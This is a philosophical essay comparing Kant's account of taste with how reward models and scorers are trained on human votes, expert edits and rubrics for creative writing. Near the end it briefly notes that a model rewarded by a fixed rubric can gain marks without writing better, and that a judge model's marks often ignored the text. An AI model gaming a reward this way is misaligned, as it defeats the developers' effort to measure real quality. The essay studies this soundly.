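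People also act on such expectations. Nguyen (2017) mentions someone who returns to an album he disliked because others have praised it, and someone who chooses an art school on testimony. The listener is doing what Kant recommends. But Nguyen denies that we can explain these cases just by saying that testimony is good enough for action, and that seems correct. Daniel could sensibly buy a cinema ticket because Ruth liked the film, but it would be strange for him to hang a painting that bores him over his bed because she calls it beautiful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nguyen later compared relying on other people's aesthetic judgments to running a marathon and taking a taxi to the finish line. He thinks we mainly value the activity of judging, not having the right verdict.

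Keren Gorodeisky and Eric Marcus argue that "aesthetic judgment" should name the state of mind people normally express when they talk about beauty. They think this is usually appreciation and only in unusual cases belief. If so, Daniel's colleague would naturally take "It's a beautiful film" to mean that Daniel had seen it and enjoyed it. *Aesthetic Rationality* starts from the observation that a person's reason for a belief both supports the belief and explains why she holds it. If the same is true of pleasure in a film, Daniel's reasons would have to be things in the film that please him, so Ruth's praise wouldn't be one of them.

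An optimist can grant this and still say that Daniel knows the film is beautiful. Daniel would only have to add that he hasn't seen it, to avoid misleading anyone. Jon Robson defends optimism against every kind of pessimist, according to *Aesthetic Testimony* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The optimists seem to have the better case about belief, but Kant doesn't need to deny it, since he was asking what entitles people to a judgment that rests on their own pleasure.

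### Is beauty like colour?

Karl Ameriks first compared beauty with colour in 1982. His comparison relies on colour being a secondary quality, one that things have because of how they affect perceivers. A tomato is red because it looks red to people with normal eyesight in daylight. Although its colour depends on us in this way, a colour-blind man who denies that it is red is mistaken. Similarly, a rose might be beautiful because it produces free play in people who judge it properly.

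Section 32 gives this some support. Kant denies that beauty is a property of the flower to which everyone's senses have to adapt. But he immediately adds that we call a thing beautiful because of the characteristic by which it "accommodates itself to our mode of apprehension". A characteristic of that kind sounds very much like a secondary quality.

Hannah Ginsborg objected in 1998 that if beauty were objective as colour is, we should be able to judge it on hearsay, which Kant doesn't allow. Daniel can learn from Ruth over the telephone that her tiles are blue, but he has to see them himself to judge whether they are beautiful.

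Ameriks replied in the same year, and Katalin Makkai defended the objectivity of taste again in 2010. The distinction between believing and judging gives their side a possible answer. After the telephone call, Daniel believes that the tiles are blue, though he hasn't seen their blue. He might also believe that they are beautiful without having made a judgment of taste. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Malcolm Budd makes a related point. To understand that something is green, a person must have experienced green, but not that thing's particular shade, and beauty could work the same way.

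This covers hearsay about things Daniel hasn't seen, but not the forest and the town, which he has seen. If he sees the tiles as green and everyone else sees them as blue, he should conclude that they are blue and have his eyes tested. If he doesn't find them beautiful and everyone else does, Kant says he needn't conclude that the others are right. So Ginsborg seems to be right about what Kant thought. Ameriks could still say that Kant should have treated the two cases alike, since Kant's theory implies that somebody in the second case has judged impurely.

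Expressivists are even further from Ameriks's position. They think that someone who calls a thing beautiful is expressing a response to it rather than describing it. On this view, Daniel can't call the film beautiful simply because he has no response to express. But the crude form of the view doesn't allow him to be mistaken about a film he has seen. More careful versions allow for truth and error, but they no longer clearly rule out relying on testimony. Allan Gibbard, who defends expressivism in ethics, accepts that another person's confidence in a norm can count in favour of accepting it oneself. In *Speculative Aesthetic Expressivism*, Robson and Sinclair (2023) try to explain the special rules for forming and revising aesthetic judgments by the function of the whole practice of making them, rather than by what each judgment expresses.

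Ginsborg's *Aesthetic Normativity and Knowing How To Go On* uses Wittgenstein's idea of knowing how to continue to explain how a response can be right even though beauty isn't objective. A pupil who has written "2, 4, 6, 8" writes "10" and takes it to be the right next step without first finding some further fact that makes it right. In the same way, Ruth might take her pleasure in the tiles to be the right response.

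The comparison helps show how she could do this without a proof. But if the pupil continued from 1,000 with 1,004 while everyone else in the class wrote 1,002, he would have to accept that he had gone wrong. Kant's poet doesn't have to conclude from his readers' disagreement that he is wrong.

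## What an average of many raters measures

In §17 Kant says that when people of all times and nations feel the same about certain objects, as far as that ever happens, their agreement is an empirical criterion of taste, though a weak one, "hardly sufficing for probability". He takes it to suggest that the taste comes from grounds lying deep in all human beings, which is not quite the same as suggesting that the objects are beautiful. The two are hard to separate, though. If readers in many countries have enjoyed Homer for more than two thousand years, local fashion can hardly explain their pleasure, and anyone who explains it by something common to all readers is close to calling the poems beautiful.

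In §18 Kant argues that even complete agreement about a thing wouldn't show that people must find it beautiful. He says that experience could hardly supply enough judgments to establish such agreement, and that no number of people happening to feel something shows that everyone must. Websites now collect millions of ratings, which partly answers the first objection but not the second.

Kant doesn't explain in §17 why agreement is such a weak sign. One reason follows from his remark in §8 that people often agree about the pleasures of the senses too. If nearly everyone likes a thing, their liking probably has a common cause, but that cause may be a shared appetite.

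### The thousand men

Later in §17 Kant describes an average of people, not of verdicts, to explain how we know what a normal human figure looks like. Everyone has seen a thousand grown men, he says, and he suggests that imagination lays their images on top of one another, like pictures projected onto the same wall. The brightest area, where most of the images overlap, shows the average height and breadth. Kant adds that we could get the same result mechanically, by adding up a thousand heights and dividing by a thousand. We can find the average head in the same way, and then the average nose on that head. He calls the resulting figure the normal idea.

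A normal idea depends on whom a person has seen, so Kant expects people in different countries to have different ones. It also can't contain anything characteristic of an individual. He therefore calls it "merely correct" and says that it pleases only because it breaks none of the conditions that a beautiful thing of its kind has to meet, not because it is beautiful. A few lines earlier he called the average stature "the stature of a beautiful man", which seems to contradict this. He probably means that a beautiful man must have roughly that stature, not that every man who has it is beautiful.

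Averaging many raters' verdicts removes what is peculiar to each rater, much as averaging many faces removes what is peculiar to each face, including anything that made one of them worth a second look. This helps when a rater's verdict on a poem reflects a personal association, such as a memory of a friend's wedding, but it also removes what is distinctive in the verdict of the only rater who has read the poem properly.

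### Two prints

Suppose a researcher asks people to rate two prints from 0 to 10. Print A is a fine drawing in plain black. Print B is a slightly weaker drawing in a warm gold that nearly everybody enjoys. In §14 Kant says that the drawing is the essential thing in a picture and that the colours lighting it up belong to its charm. Suppose, then, that each rating is the sum of three things:

rating = pleasure in the form + charm + personal deviation

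The deviations differ from person to person, average to zero, and have a standard deviation of 2. For print A, the pleasure in the form is 6 and the charm is 0. For print B, they are 5 and 2. This is an illustration, not Kant's model. He doesn't measure pleasures, and in §14 he calls it a common error to think that charm can add to the beauty of a form. But someone who makes that error may well add the charm to the pleasure in the form when she fills in a questionnaire.

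The average ratings will be close to 6 for A and 7 for B. With 100 raters, the standard error, which is the typical distance between a sample's average and the true one, is 2 divided by the square root of 100, or 0.2. With 10,000 raters it is 0.02, so the researcher can be almost certain that people rate B higher. But she still cannot tell that A has the better form, because adding raters averages out personal deviations without reducing the effect of charm.

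In one respect, the larger sample makes things worse, because it hides how much people disagree. If the deviations follow a bell curve and are independent for the two prints, a person picked at random has a 64% chance of rating B higher, so more than a third of people would put A first. The averages of 100 people would still put B first more than 99.9% of the time.

The researcher could discover the charm by printing both drawings in black and asking again, which would lower B's average to 5. Ruth could similarly test her remark about the sonnet by changing the order of the words. But the researcher would have to suspect the colour first, so the average still includes the effect of any charm nobody has thought of.

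Suppose half the raters give print C a 9 and the other half give it a 3. Its average is 6, the same as A's, but both halves would reject that rating. On Kant's theory, people who judge purely can't disagree, so at least half of these raters have made a mistake. If the researcher reports the spread of the ratings as well as the average, readers will see that opinion is split, but not which half, if either, is right.

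### A jury of 101

The best-known argument for trusting a majority comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. He imagined a group of judges voting on a question with two possible answers. If each judge is right more than half the time and they judge independently, the majority is more likely to be right than a single judge, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. For example, if 101 judges are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

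The theorem would be a powerful argument against Kant's man who keeps to his own judgment of beauty when a hundred others disagree, if beauty met the theorem's conditions. One condition is that there is a right answer. Kant can accept this, since he thinks each party to a quarrel about beauty takes the other to be wrong. Most people in the surveys by Cova and colleagues would not accept that there is a right answer.

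The theorem also requires each judge to be right more than half the time. Suppose the question is which of the two prints has the better form, and people name the print they rated higher. Because of the gold, each person has only a 36% chance of being right. Adding more judges then makes the majority less likely to be right, and a majority of 101 such judges would be right about once in 500 times.

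The condition of independence is easier to overlook. Suppose again that each judge is right 60% of the time, but now a quarter of the works have a charm that fools everyone, and each judge is right 80% of the time on the rest. Three quarters of 80% is 60%, so individually these judges are as good as Condorcet's. But their majority will be wrong about every charming work, so it can't be right more than 75% of the time, however many judges vote. Judges who see how others have voted before they vote are not independent either, even if the work has no such charm.

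### How much of taste is shared

So far the numbers have been invented. Psychologists have measured how much of people's liking for things they really do share, mostly with faces, and for a long time they worked with averages. Averages of this kind are very stable. In *Cross-Cultural Agreement in Facial Attractiveness Preferences*, the averages for each group of observers had a reliability (Cronbach's alpha) above 0.92, where 1 is the maximum. That sounds like near unanimity, but alpha rises with the number of raters. If any two raters' scores have a correlation of *r*, then for *n* raters it is roughly

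*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 50 raters, an average correlation of only 0.2 between raters is enough for an alpha of 0.93. A group's average rating can therefore be very stable even though its members agree rather little with one another.

Researchers measure how much raters have in common by checking whether people agree with each other as closely as they agree with their own earlier ratings. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, participants rated the same faces twice. When they judged how masculine or feminine an unfamiliar face was, one person's two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.87, and ratings by two different people had a correlation of 0.79, so almost everything that was stable from one rating to the next was shared. For how dominant a face looked, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37. Dividing 0.37 by 0.62 suggests that only about 60% of what was stable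 was shared, and the rest was particular to each rater.

The psychologist Hönekopp applied this kind of analysis to the attractiveness of faces. According to *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, he found that only about half of the stable variation in people's ratings was shared, and he pointed out that earlier researchers had made attractiveness look like a matter of consensus by studying averages. The paper itself reached a similar conclusion about singing and speaking voices.

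*Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016) used the same methods to compare faces with abstract art. Ninety-five women rated the attractiveness of 100 faces and how much they liked 100 abstract works. Private taste accounted for 40% of taste in the faces and 75% in the art.

This result is awkward for Kant. Abstract pictures represent nothing, so they should be good examples of free beauty, and people should agree about them if they agree about anything. Instead, the women agreed more about faces, where sexual attraction and other interests are hard to exclude. A Kantian can answer that the women said how much they liked the pictures, not whether the pictures were beautiful, and that people are entitled to differ in what they like. That answer is fair, but it also means the result can't support Kant.

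The percentages also depend on what the researchers show. According to the study of voices, Hönekopp's figure changed considerably depending on how varied the faces were. If someone mixed a few dozen smudged photocopies in with the abstract pictures, the raters would probably agree much more, even though their tastes hadn't changed.

Even the shared part is not what Kant means by universal. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* explains that if every judge rated smiling faces as more attractive, the effect would belong to the shared part. A smile is a good example of a charm. Likewise, in the illustration with the prints, the pleasure in the gold would count as shared taste along with the pleasure in the drawing.

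Leder and colleagues also told half of the women to ignore their own taste and rate according to other people's. This affected the ratings of faces more than those of the art, perhaps because people know much better which faces others admire than which abstract pictures they admire. The instruction sounds like Kant's advice in §40 to take up other people's standpoint, but these women had to guess at a taste they might not share.

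### What a scorer learns from votes

Programmers now train models on many human verdicts so that the models can score works nobody has rated. When they use the scores to train another model, they call the scorer a reward model. They usually collect comparisons rather than ratings, since people find it easier to say which of two stories is better than to give each a number.

In the most common method, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, the scorer gives each work a number *u*. The method assumes that a person prefers work *a* to work *b* with the probability

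*e*^*u*(*a*) / (*e*^*u*(*a*) + *e*^*u*(*b*))

If two works have the same score, a voter is equally likely to prefer either one. A one-point lead raises the probability for the higher-scoring work to about 73%. During training, the program adjusts the scores to make the votes people actually cast as probable as possible.

The formula has no term for who is voting. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when voters differ, a scorer given unlimited votes on randomly chosen pairs ranks works by their Borda count, an old voting rule that here amounts to the average probability that a work wins a comparison with another. The paper also proves that this ranking is the same as the ranking by average rating if people's deviations are independent and follow the same pattern for every work. Prints A and B meet that condition, so a scorer would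 put B first, gold included.

Print C doesn't meet it. Suppose, to keep the sums simple, that everyone gives A exactly 6 and B exactly 7, and that each person votes for the print she rated higher:

| Print | Ratings | Average rating | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 from everyone | 6 | 25% |
| B | 7 from everyone | 7 | 75% |
| C | 9 from half, 3 from half | 6 | 50% |

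A and C have the same average, but the scorer puts C above A. If the people who dislike C gave it 1 instead of 3, its average would fall to 5. No vote would change, so C would still rank above A. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that no method can always recover the order of the averages from comparisons alone.

They give a case where this does harm. A company trains an assistant for college applicants by asking customers which answers they prefer. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. The grant matters enormously to a few, while reading about it only briefly bores the others, but a vote counts their preferences equally. They add that giving more weight to strong feelings could also be dangerous, because it would favour whoever has the most extreme preferences.

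It isn't obvious whether Kant should prefer averaging ratings of beauty or counting votes. An average reflects how strongly people feel, but a strong feeling can come from a memory or a grudge as easily as from free play. Counting votes gives everyone equal weight, including people who barely looked at the object.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a scorer that gives each work a range of scores instead of one number. They tested it on comparisons of chatbot answers in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. When they trained it on each set alone, differences between the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for one set and 77% for the other. When they mixed the sets, the figure fell to 53%, so the method revealed a conflict that no label in the data recorded. Such a scorer would probably detect that people disagree about print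 C, but it wouldn't detect anything wrong with print B, because nobody disagrees about the gold.

### Upvotes and edits

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained scorers on short stories from a Reddit forum where members write stories in response to prompts and readers vote for the ones they like. The researchers paired stories written for the same prompt and counted the one with more votes as better.

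The researchers knew that the votes depended on more than the quality of the stories. A story gathers more votes the longer it has been online, so they used a pair only if the story with more votes had appeared later. That story was the longer one in 65% of the pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. When they skipped this last step, the scorer strongly favoured the longer of two stories. Like Daniel when he tries to discount his niece's part in the play, they could discount only the influences they had thought of. They say it is unclear what else affects the votes, and they cite research suggesting that people vote partly for personal and social reasons.

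Their best scorers agreed with the votes on 78% of the test pairs, compared with 73% for the best general-purpose language model without this training. The researchers had left out pairs with similar numbers of votes, so the test covered only pairs where the forum had a clear favourite. They then had language models write new stories and asked 46 people in the United States and Britain to compare the story the scorer ranked highest for each prompt with the one it ranked lowest. The participants chose the highest-ranked story 57% of the time and the lowest-ranked 41%. That is better than chance, but not by much for a comparison between the top and bottom of 64 stories. Fein and colleagues say the scorers capture the consensus preferences of Reddit's users, who are more often male, educated and middle-aged than the general population.

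Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used expert edits instead. They trained scoring models on 1,282 paragraphs that language models had written and expert writers had edited, so that the edited version would score higher. The best model matched 74% of 4,729 human verdicts on pairs of texts. When nine experienced writers compared texts, they preferred the one it scored higher 66% of the time, and 72% when the scores were more than a point apart.

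Experts supplied most of the 4,729 verdicts, but 1,959 came from members of the public who had compared chatbot answers. The researchers deliberately included the public's verdicts to represent both perspectives. The 74% therefore measures agreement with a mixture of the two groups, which wouldn't matter much if experts and the public wanted the same things from a piece of writing.

### Trained readers and general readers

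In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked people with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual American degree in creative writing, to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. Three language models, since replaced by newer ones, did the same. Then 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 other college-educated readers compared pairs of excerpts, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which.

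The MFA-trained readers strongly preferred the human writing (an odds ratio of 0.13, where 1 would mean no preference). The general readers leaned the other way, choosing the model's excerpt for quality in 50 to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model. Pooling all 544 readers with one vote each would have given the general readers 95% of the votes, and the result would barely have reflected the experts' opinion.

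The general readers also hardly agreed among themselves. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.41 for the MFA-trained readers and 0.08 for the general readers. The average can still show a clear preference when agreement is this low. If each reader independently has a 60% chance of choosing the model's excerpt, two readers will make the same choice only 52% of the time, but in a large group the model's excerpt will almost certainly get most of the votes.

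The experts may agree because they judge better. Kant says that practice sharpens taste, and the study gives some reason to think that it had done so here. The MFA-trained readers were put off partly by clichés. Someone who has seen a phrase two hundred times may find it unbearable even if it sounds lovely to a newer reader, and the experienced reader has noticed something real about it. But the experts may also agree because they were trained the same way, like listeners who grew up with the same musical scale. Many of them also had some stake in the outcome, because they had written excerpts for the study, though they never judged their own.

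A further result is evidence that the MFA-trained readers were not just defending their profession. The researchers trained one of the models on the complete works of each of 30 authors and repeated the comparison. The MFA-trained readers now preferred the model's excerpts too, with an estimated probability of 58%, compared with 70% for the general readers. They also agreed with one another more than before (kappa 0.67).

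Experts agree more on some questions than on others. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) lists results from an earlier study in which experts applied pass/fail tests to 48 stories. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.66 on theme and 0.27 on coherence. In *RAVEL* (2026), two hired writing experts scored each text, and their kappa was 0.71. So a developer who wants expert verdicts still has to decide which experts to ask and what to ask them. For *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), professional screenwriters chose between the stories in 500 pairs. The readers on Reddit might well have chosen differently.

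### Where the disagreement goes

People who use a scorer rarely see this disagreement, because researchers usually remove it before or during training. The RAVEL researchers averaged the two experts' scores for each text. This gives a text scored 9 and 3 the same 6 as a text scored 6 twice, so it hides the diversity of human judgments that the researchers say it preserved. For *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), three people commented on each pair of creative texts, and a language model then merged the comments and resolved the conflicts between them.

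The way ratings are combined can also change which group scores higher. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers judged 30 Korean essays, some by students and some by language models. On creativity of expression, the student essays received one more positive rating than the essays by the model Qwen2. But if an essay counts as creative only when at least two of the three readers rate it so, Qwen2 had two creative essays and the students had one. Neither way of counting is a mistake, and Kant gives no reason to prefer one of them.

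Researchers sometimes ask a language model for several verdicts instead of asking people. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes taking seven verdicts from the judge on each comparison of creative writing. The paper notes that this averages out random variation in the judge's answers but can't remove disagreement that comes from real ambiguity about which text is better. Likewise, having 10,000 people look at the prints made the average more precise without changing what it measured.

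In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) gathered 317 million human verdicts on 2.8 million texts. They state the usual assumption openly, writing a preference as the sum of several shared parts and a remainder, which they label "noise & personal preference". This is a sensible way to predict what a group will choose, but for Kant the remainder contains two very different kinds of judgment. A reader who loves a story because it is set in her home town is not entitled to claim everyone's agreement, while a reader who sees what the rest have missed may be the only person entitled to claim it.

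### When an average is evidence

If Guyer is right, Ruth predicts that people would share her pleasure under ideal circumstances, and ratings are the sort of evidence she needs. Her prediction becomes more probable if a thousand people enjoy a song in fairly good circumstances. They should have listened to the end without distraction, not known what the others thought, and heard enough music before to have some basis for judging. Few people who vote on websites meet these conditions, but a careful researcher could find people who do.

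She should also choose people who differ from one another, which matters more than how many she chooses. If the gold of print B pleases only half of them, B's average drops to 6, the same as A's. If it pleases a quarter, B's average is 5.5, below A's. A charm that depends on where people live or how they grew up pleases everyone in a narrow sample but only a minority in a broad one. So Kant's criterion in §17 makes good sense, because he asks for agreement among all times and peoples, not merely for a lot of agreement.

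The study of faces across cultures is a modest test of this kind. African and Scottish observers rated 179 African and Scottish faces, and the two groups' ratings correlated at 0.62 overall, 0.75 for the Scottish faces and 0.49 for the African ones. So the groups agreed a good deal, but how much depended on the faces. Anyone who had used only the Scottish faces would have overestimated how much people agree.

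Someone who takes Ruth's "ought" as a genuine demand can also use such results, though less directly. If a varied group of attentive people enjoys print A and finds B ordinary in black and white, Ruth, who loves B, has a reason to ask whether it is the gold she loves. She still has to judge the print for herself.

Some charms may please people everywhere, as health does in Kant's example. If gold is one of them, B will score 7 in every country, however varied the raters are. The ratings will then be the same as if B really were the more beautiful print. The researcher could still detect the gold's effect by printing both drawings in black, but she would have little reason to think of this when every country agrees.

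## Whether a trained scorer could state the grounds of its verdicts

The researcher wouldn't have to print both drawings in black if the people who preferred print B could tell her that they liked the gold. A scorer trained on their votes might also explain its scores. Before we expect that of a scorer, we can ask how well people explain their own preferences.

### Ruling out everything else

When Ruth finds a song beautiful, she knows that it pleased her but may not know where the pleasure came from, and its source determines whether she can expect Daniel to share it. Kant's method in §8 requires her to set aside everything agreeable or good, so she goes through a list of such sources. She isn't thinking of how popular the song would be at a party, she isn't attracted to the singer, and the song reminds her of nobody. If all this is true and the list is complete, she must be enjoying the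 song's form.

Doctors sometimes diagnose an illness this way when they have no direct test for it, and Ruth's method and theirs can fail in the same two ways. Ruth may rule out something that did affect her, because she has forgotten that the song was playing when she met an old friend. Or the real source may not be on her list, as with the man who liked leaning barns and had no interest to rule out. Kant admits the first kind of mistake but says nothing about the second.

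Ruth wouldn't need the list if she could tell from the pleasure what caused it. Kant's readers disagree about whether she can. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Guyer thinks that the pleasure is "opaque" and that free play merely causes it. On this view, Ruth can't tell the cause from the feeling, just as she can't tell from a headache whether wine or the weather caused it. Henry Allison thinks that the pleasure makes her aware of the free play. He has some support in §9, where Kant says that people feel the harmony between imagination and understanding.

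If Allison is right, it is puzzling that people make so many mistakes. He could answer that someone looking at print B does feel the free play that the drawing produces, but also enjoys the gold and can't tell how much each contributes to the pleasure. That is plausible, but it gives up most of what made his reading attractive. Before Ruth speaks for everyone, she needs to know that her pleasure comes only from free play, and she can't learn that from being aware of the free play.

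Rachel Zuckert argues that every pleasure makes a person aware of wanting to stay in her present state of mind. This may well be true, but someone in a warm bath wants that too, so the awareness wouldn't help Ruth tell beauty from comfort. Alix Cohen thinks that feelings point to something only through our interpretation of them, in which case Ruth could misinterpret hers.

Guyer's view explains the mistakes most simply. On his view, Ruth's account of why she likes the song is a hypothesis. This fits well with Kant's remark in §12 that nobody can establish in advance of experience that a particular thing will cause pleasure. If Guyer is right, the researcher who prints the drawing in black may learn more about what Ruth has been enjoying than she can by reflecting on it.

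### Three answers to "why?"

Suppose a scorer trained on readers' votes gives a short story 8.1 out of 10, and Daniel asks why. He might mean any of three things.

A programmer can find out what caused a score by editing the story and seeing whether the score changes. The cause could be something no reader cares about, such as a blank line between paragraphs, which happened to be common in the stories that won.

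He might instead want to know which criteria predict that readers will approve of a story. To find out, Fein and colleagues read 50 of their pairs of Reddit stories. The winning stories often had a surprising twist or a good joke, such as one in which a tyrant queen defeats her opponents by being absurdly polite. Many losing stories felt dry or were hard to follow, such as a science-fiction tale with too many characters and a shifting point of view. These observations may be right about readers even if twists don't affect the scorer's numbers. Writers who think of good twists may also vary the length of their sentences, and the scorer may be responding to that instead.

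Or Daniel might be asking why he ought to find the story beautiful. The programmer's experiment can show him that blank lines raise the score, and a list of readers' preferences can show him that people on Reddit enjoy twists, but neither gives him a reason to find it beautiful himself. On Kant's account, Ruth couldn't give him a proof either. But she takes pleasure in the story and believes that her pleasure comes from powers Daniel also has, so she can offer her judgment as an example of how everyone ought to judge. Programmers can fit a scorer to votes without giving it any capacity for pleasure, and if it feels none, its verdict can't serve as such an example.

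### What the number means

It isn't obvious what kind of judgment a score of 8.1 expresses. Seo (2024), in *Unexplainability of Artificial Intelligence Judgments and Functional Implementation in Kant's Perspective*, applies Kant's division of judgments by quantity to a program that outputs 1 when a picture contains a human face. We can't tell from the 1 alone whether to read it as "This image has a human face" or as a statement about some or all images of that type.

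Since we know how the scorer arrived at the story's 8.1, the most natural reading is that readers tend to prefer stories like this one. Like "roses in general are beautiful", that claim may be true and useful, but it isn't a judgment of taste.

However, someone who generalises about roses may have started from her own pleasure in one rose after another, whereas the scorer's numbers summarise other people's choices. There is also no name for the kind "stories like this one". The scorer processes every word of the story, and changing one word can change the score. This sensitivity to detail doesn't by itself make the verdict singular in the way Ruth's is, though a defender of scorers might say it does. If the gardener's catalogue had a photograph of the new rose so sharp that she could count the veins in its petals, her expectation that the rose would be beautiful would be more reliable, but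 it would still be an expectation.

### Is an accurate scorer a rule for beauty?

Scorers also suggest an objection to Kant's claim that there can be no rule for beauty:

1. A scorer is a fixed calculation that turns a text into a number.
2. A fixed calculation is a rule.
3. So if a scorer always agreed with good judges, there would be a rule that picks out the beautiful texts.
4. Kant says that no such rule is possible.
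5. So a perfectly accurate scorer would refute Kant.

A Kantian might reject the second step because a concept is a rule that people can state and apply, and nobody can state a calculation with billions of numbers in it. This defence is weak, because whether beauty can be proved shouldn't depend on how long a calculation is. A person with enough time and paper could do the sums, and a programmer might one day shorten them to a page.

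The fourth step is more doubtful, because Kant's arguments in §§17 and 34 are about proof. When the clerk finishes his sums and gets 8.1, he learns that good judges will probably approve of the story, but he still has to read it to find it beautiful himself. He trusts the calculation only because its results have matched the verdicts of people who read the stories. If the next story to score 8.1 bored all of those people, the programmers would adjust the scorer rather than conclude that the readers had been pleased without noticing.

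Thermometers pose a problem for this reply. People first trusted them because their readings matched what felt hot and cold, but now a nurse trusts the thermometer over a shivering, feverish patient who says he is cold. It isn't obvious why a scorer with a long enough record couldn't overrule a bored reader in the same way. The best answer is that heat also melts ice, boils water and makes metal expand, and these effects agree with one another whatever the patient feels. Beauty, according to Kant, "is nothing by itself" without reference to somebody's feeling (§9), so nothing outside people's verdicts could show that the scorer was right and all the good judges were wrong.

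This answer depends on Kant's claim that beauty isn't a property of things. Someone who agrees with Ameriks that beauty is like colour could say that a scorer calibrated to good judges may correct a bad judge, just as an instrument calibrated to normal eyesight may correct a colour-blind person. Kant could accept part of this, since he allows that other people's verdicts may give us a reason to look again.

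Kant's remarks about genius suggest that no description drawn from existing works will fit the next original one. A scorer that agreed with good judges about original works as well would show that he was wrong about this, but even the best scorers that Fein and colleagues trained are far from that level of agreement.

### Learning from models

In one respect, programmers train scorers much as Kant thinks people should train their taste, with examples more than precepts. In §32 Kant compares taste to religion, where one example of virtue or holiness accomplishes more than general precepts. Fein and colleagues trained their scorers on 43,827 pairs of stories, and the scorers that only had to choose between stories received no precepts about plot or style.

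In §17 Kant says that someone who successfully imitates a model shows skill, but shows taste only if he can judge the model itself. If a forger painted a Vermeer that deceived dealers, we would learn more about his taste by asking him which of the real Vermeers are weak.

A scorer learns to imitate verdicts, but it can to some extent correct one verdict in light of the others. If a story got many votes because its author was popular, the scorer may still give it a low number, because it receives only the text and similar stories did badly. It can't easily correct the whole pattern, since training counts every departure from that pattern as an error. Kant's young poet, by contrast, can decide that the entire public has bad taste. He was probably mistaken, but a person who could never think this would have no taste of his own.

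New kinds of work would be a good test of how much a scorer has learned. Suppose programmers trained one on experienced readers' choices between pairs of regular sonnets, then gave it Hopkins's "Pied Beauty" along with a dozen dull poems of about the same length. If it had learned only to recognise regular fourteen-line poems, it would give them all low scores. If it put Hopkins far above the rest, it would have learned something beyond the outward features of sonnets that carries over to an unfamiliar form.

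Somebody would still have to judge that Hopkins belonged at the top. He wrote "Pied Beauty" in 1877, but it wasn't published until 1918, and readers then needed time to get used to him. When a work is original, there may be no settled verdict to test the scorer against, and a scorer that agreed with the first readers might repeat their mistakes.

Ready-made scorers have done badly on unfamiliar writing. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports a test on 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese, in eight genres that included poetry, scripts and advertising. Language models wrote the texts, and 11 trained annotators scored them from 0, for fundamentally flawed work, to 3, for work creative enough to publish. The researchers screened out texts with serious errors and pairs in which one text was much longer than the other. Four ordinary scorers, which output only a number, picked the text the annotators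 preferred 52.7% of the time on average, barely better than chance. One scorer was right about 81.8% of the Chinese poetry pairs but only 21.7% of the English script pairs.

The paper concludes that such scorers mostly learn to detect errors. This seems likely for these four, one of which was built for mathematics, but it doesn't follow that scorers trained on stories do the same.

### Putting the criteria first

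A developer who wants reasons can also start by writing them into a rubric, instead of fitting a scorer to votes. A language model then marks each new story against each criterion, and the marks serve as the reward for training the model that writes the stories.

*RARE* (2026) describes two ways of finding the criteria. A program can extract a checklist from the instructions the writer received, or it can compare texts that people preferred with texts they rejected and look for what distinguishes them. It can then drop any criterion that ranks those pairs the wrong way round. A checklist suits an obituary, which has a definite purpose. Criteria found by comparing texts are the kind that predict approval. If "includes a twist" is kept, that is because people preferred the stories with twists.

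A rubric score is made up of marks, so the marks show the developer the grounds of the score only if the judge model based them on the text in front of it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this by keeping a conversation and a criterion fixed and changing the answer so that the evidence for meeting the criterion was reversed. A judge that was checking the answers should have reversed its verdict every time. Across 493 pairs, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did so in only 37.7%. It is a small, older model, and stronger judges may do much better, but a completed rubric alone doesn't show that the marks depended on the text.

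Criteria can also become less useful during training. Suppose a rubric gives a mark to any story that opens with a concrete image. After enough training, every story may open with one, such as rain on a window, and the criterion no longer separates good stories from bad ones. *RARE* warns that fixed criteria can fail in this way, and that a model rewarded by an incomplete list may gain marks without writing any better. Its method replaces the criteria that have stopped being useful and keeps the rest.

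Kant would expect the list to need revising, just as a reader revises her rule about sonnets when a poem that fits it turns out dull. But the reader revises her rule because of what she feels. The replacements in *RARE* come from a model that looks for differences among the latest outputs, and a difference between two scripts isn't by itself a reason to prefer one of them.

*Writer-R1* (2026) uses the same rubrics to guide the model while it writes and to reward it afterwards. If Batteux had given a poet his rules and then marked the poem by them, his marks would be perfectly consistent, but Kant would still not accept them as proof that the poem was beautiful.

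### Reasons before the verdict

Another method is to have the scorer generate reasons before it chooses. Fein and colleagues compared three kinds of scorer. The first gave each story a number, the second answered A or B for the better of two stories, and the third generated reasons before answering A or B. The third kind had learned from reasons that GPT-4.1, a general-purpose language model, produced for the training pairs. The best scorers of the first two kinds agreed with readers' votes 78% of the time, but those that generated reasons reached only 72%. The researchers also found that discussion of the plot in judge models' explanations was associated with correct verdicts, by 14.8%, while most other features made little difference.

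*Beyond Correctness* reports the opposite result, with 81.8% accuracy for scorers that reason first and 52.7% for ordinary ones. But the 81.8% comes from the best of three reasoning models, and only on the English pairs. The average for all three models over both languages is about 65%, which reduces the advantage from 29 points to about 12. The results table also lists almost identical English figures for two different ordinary scorers in all eight genres, which looks like a copying mistake.

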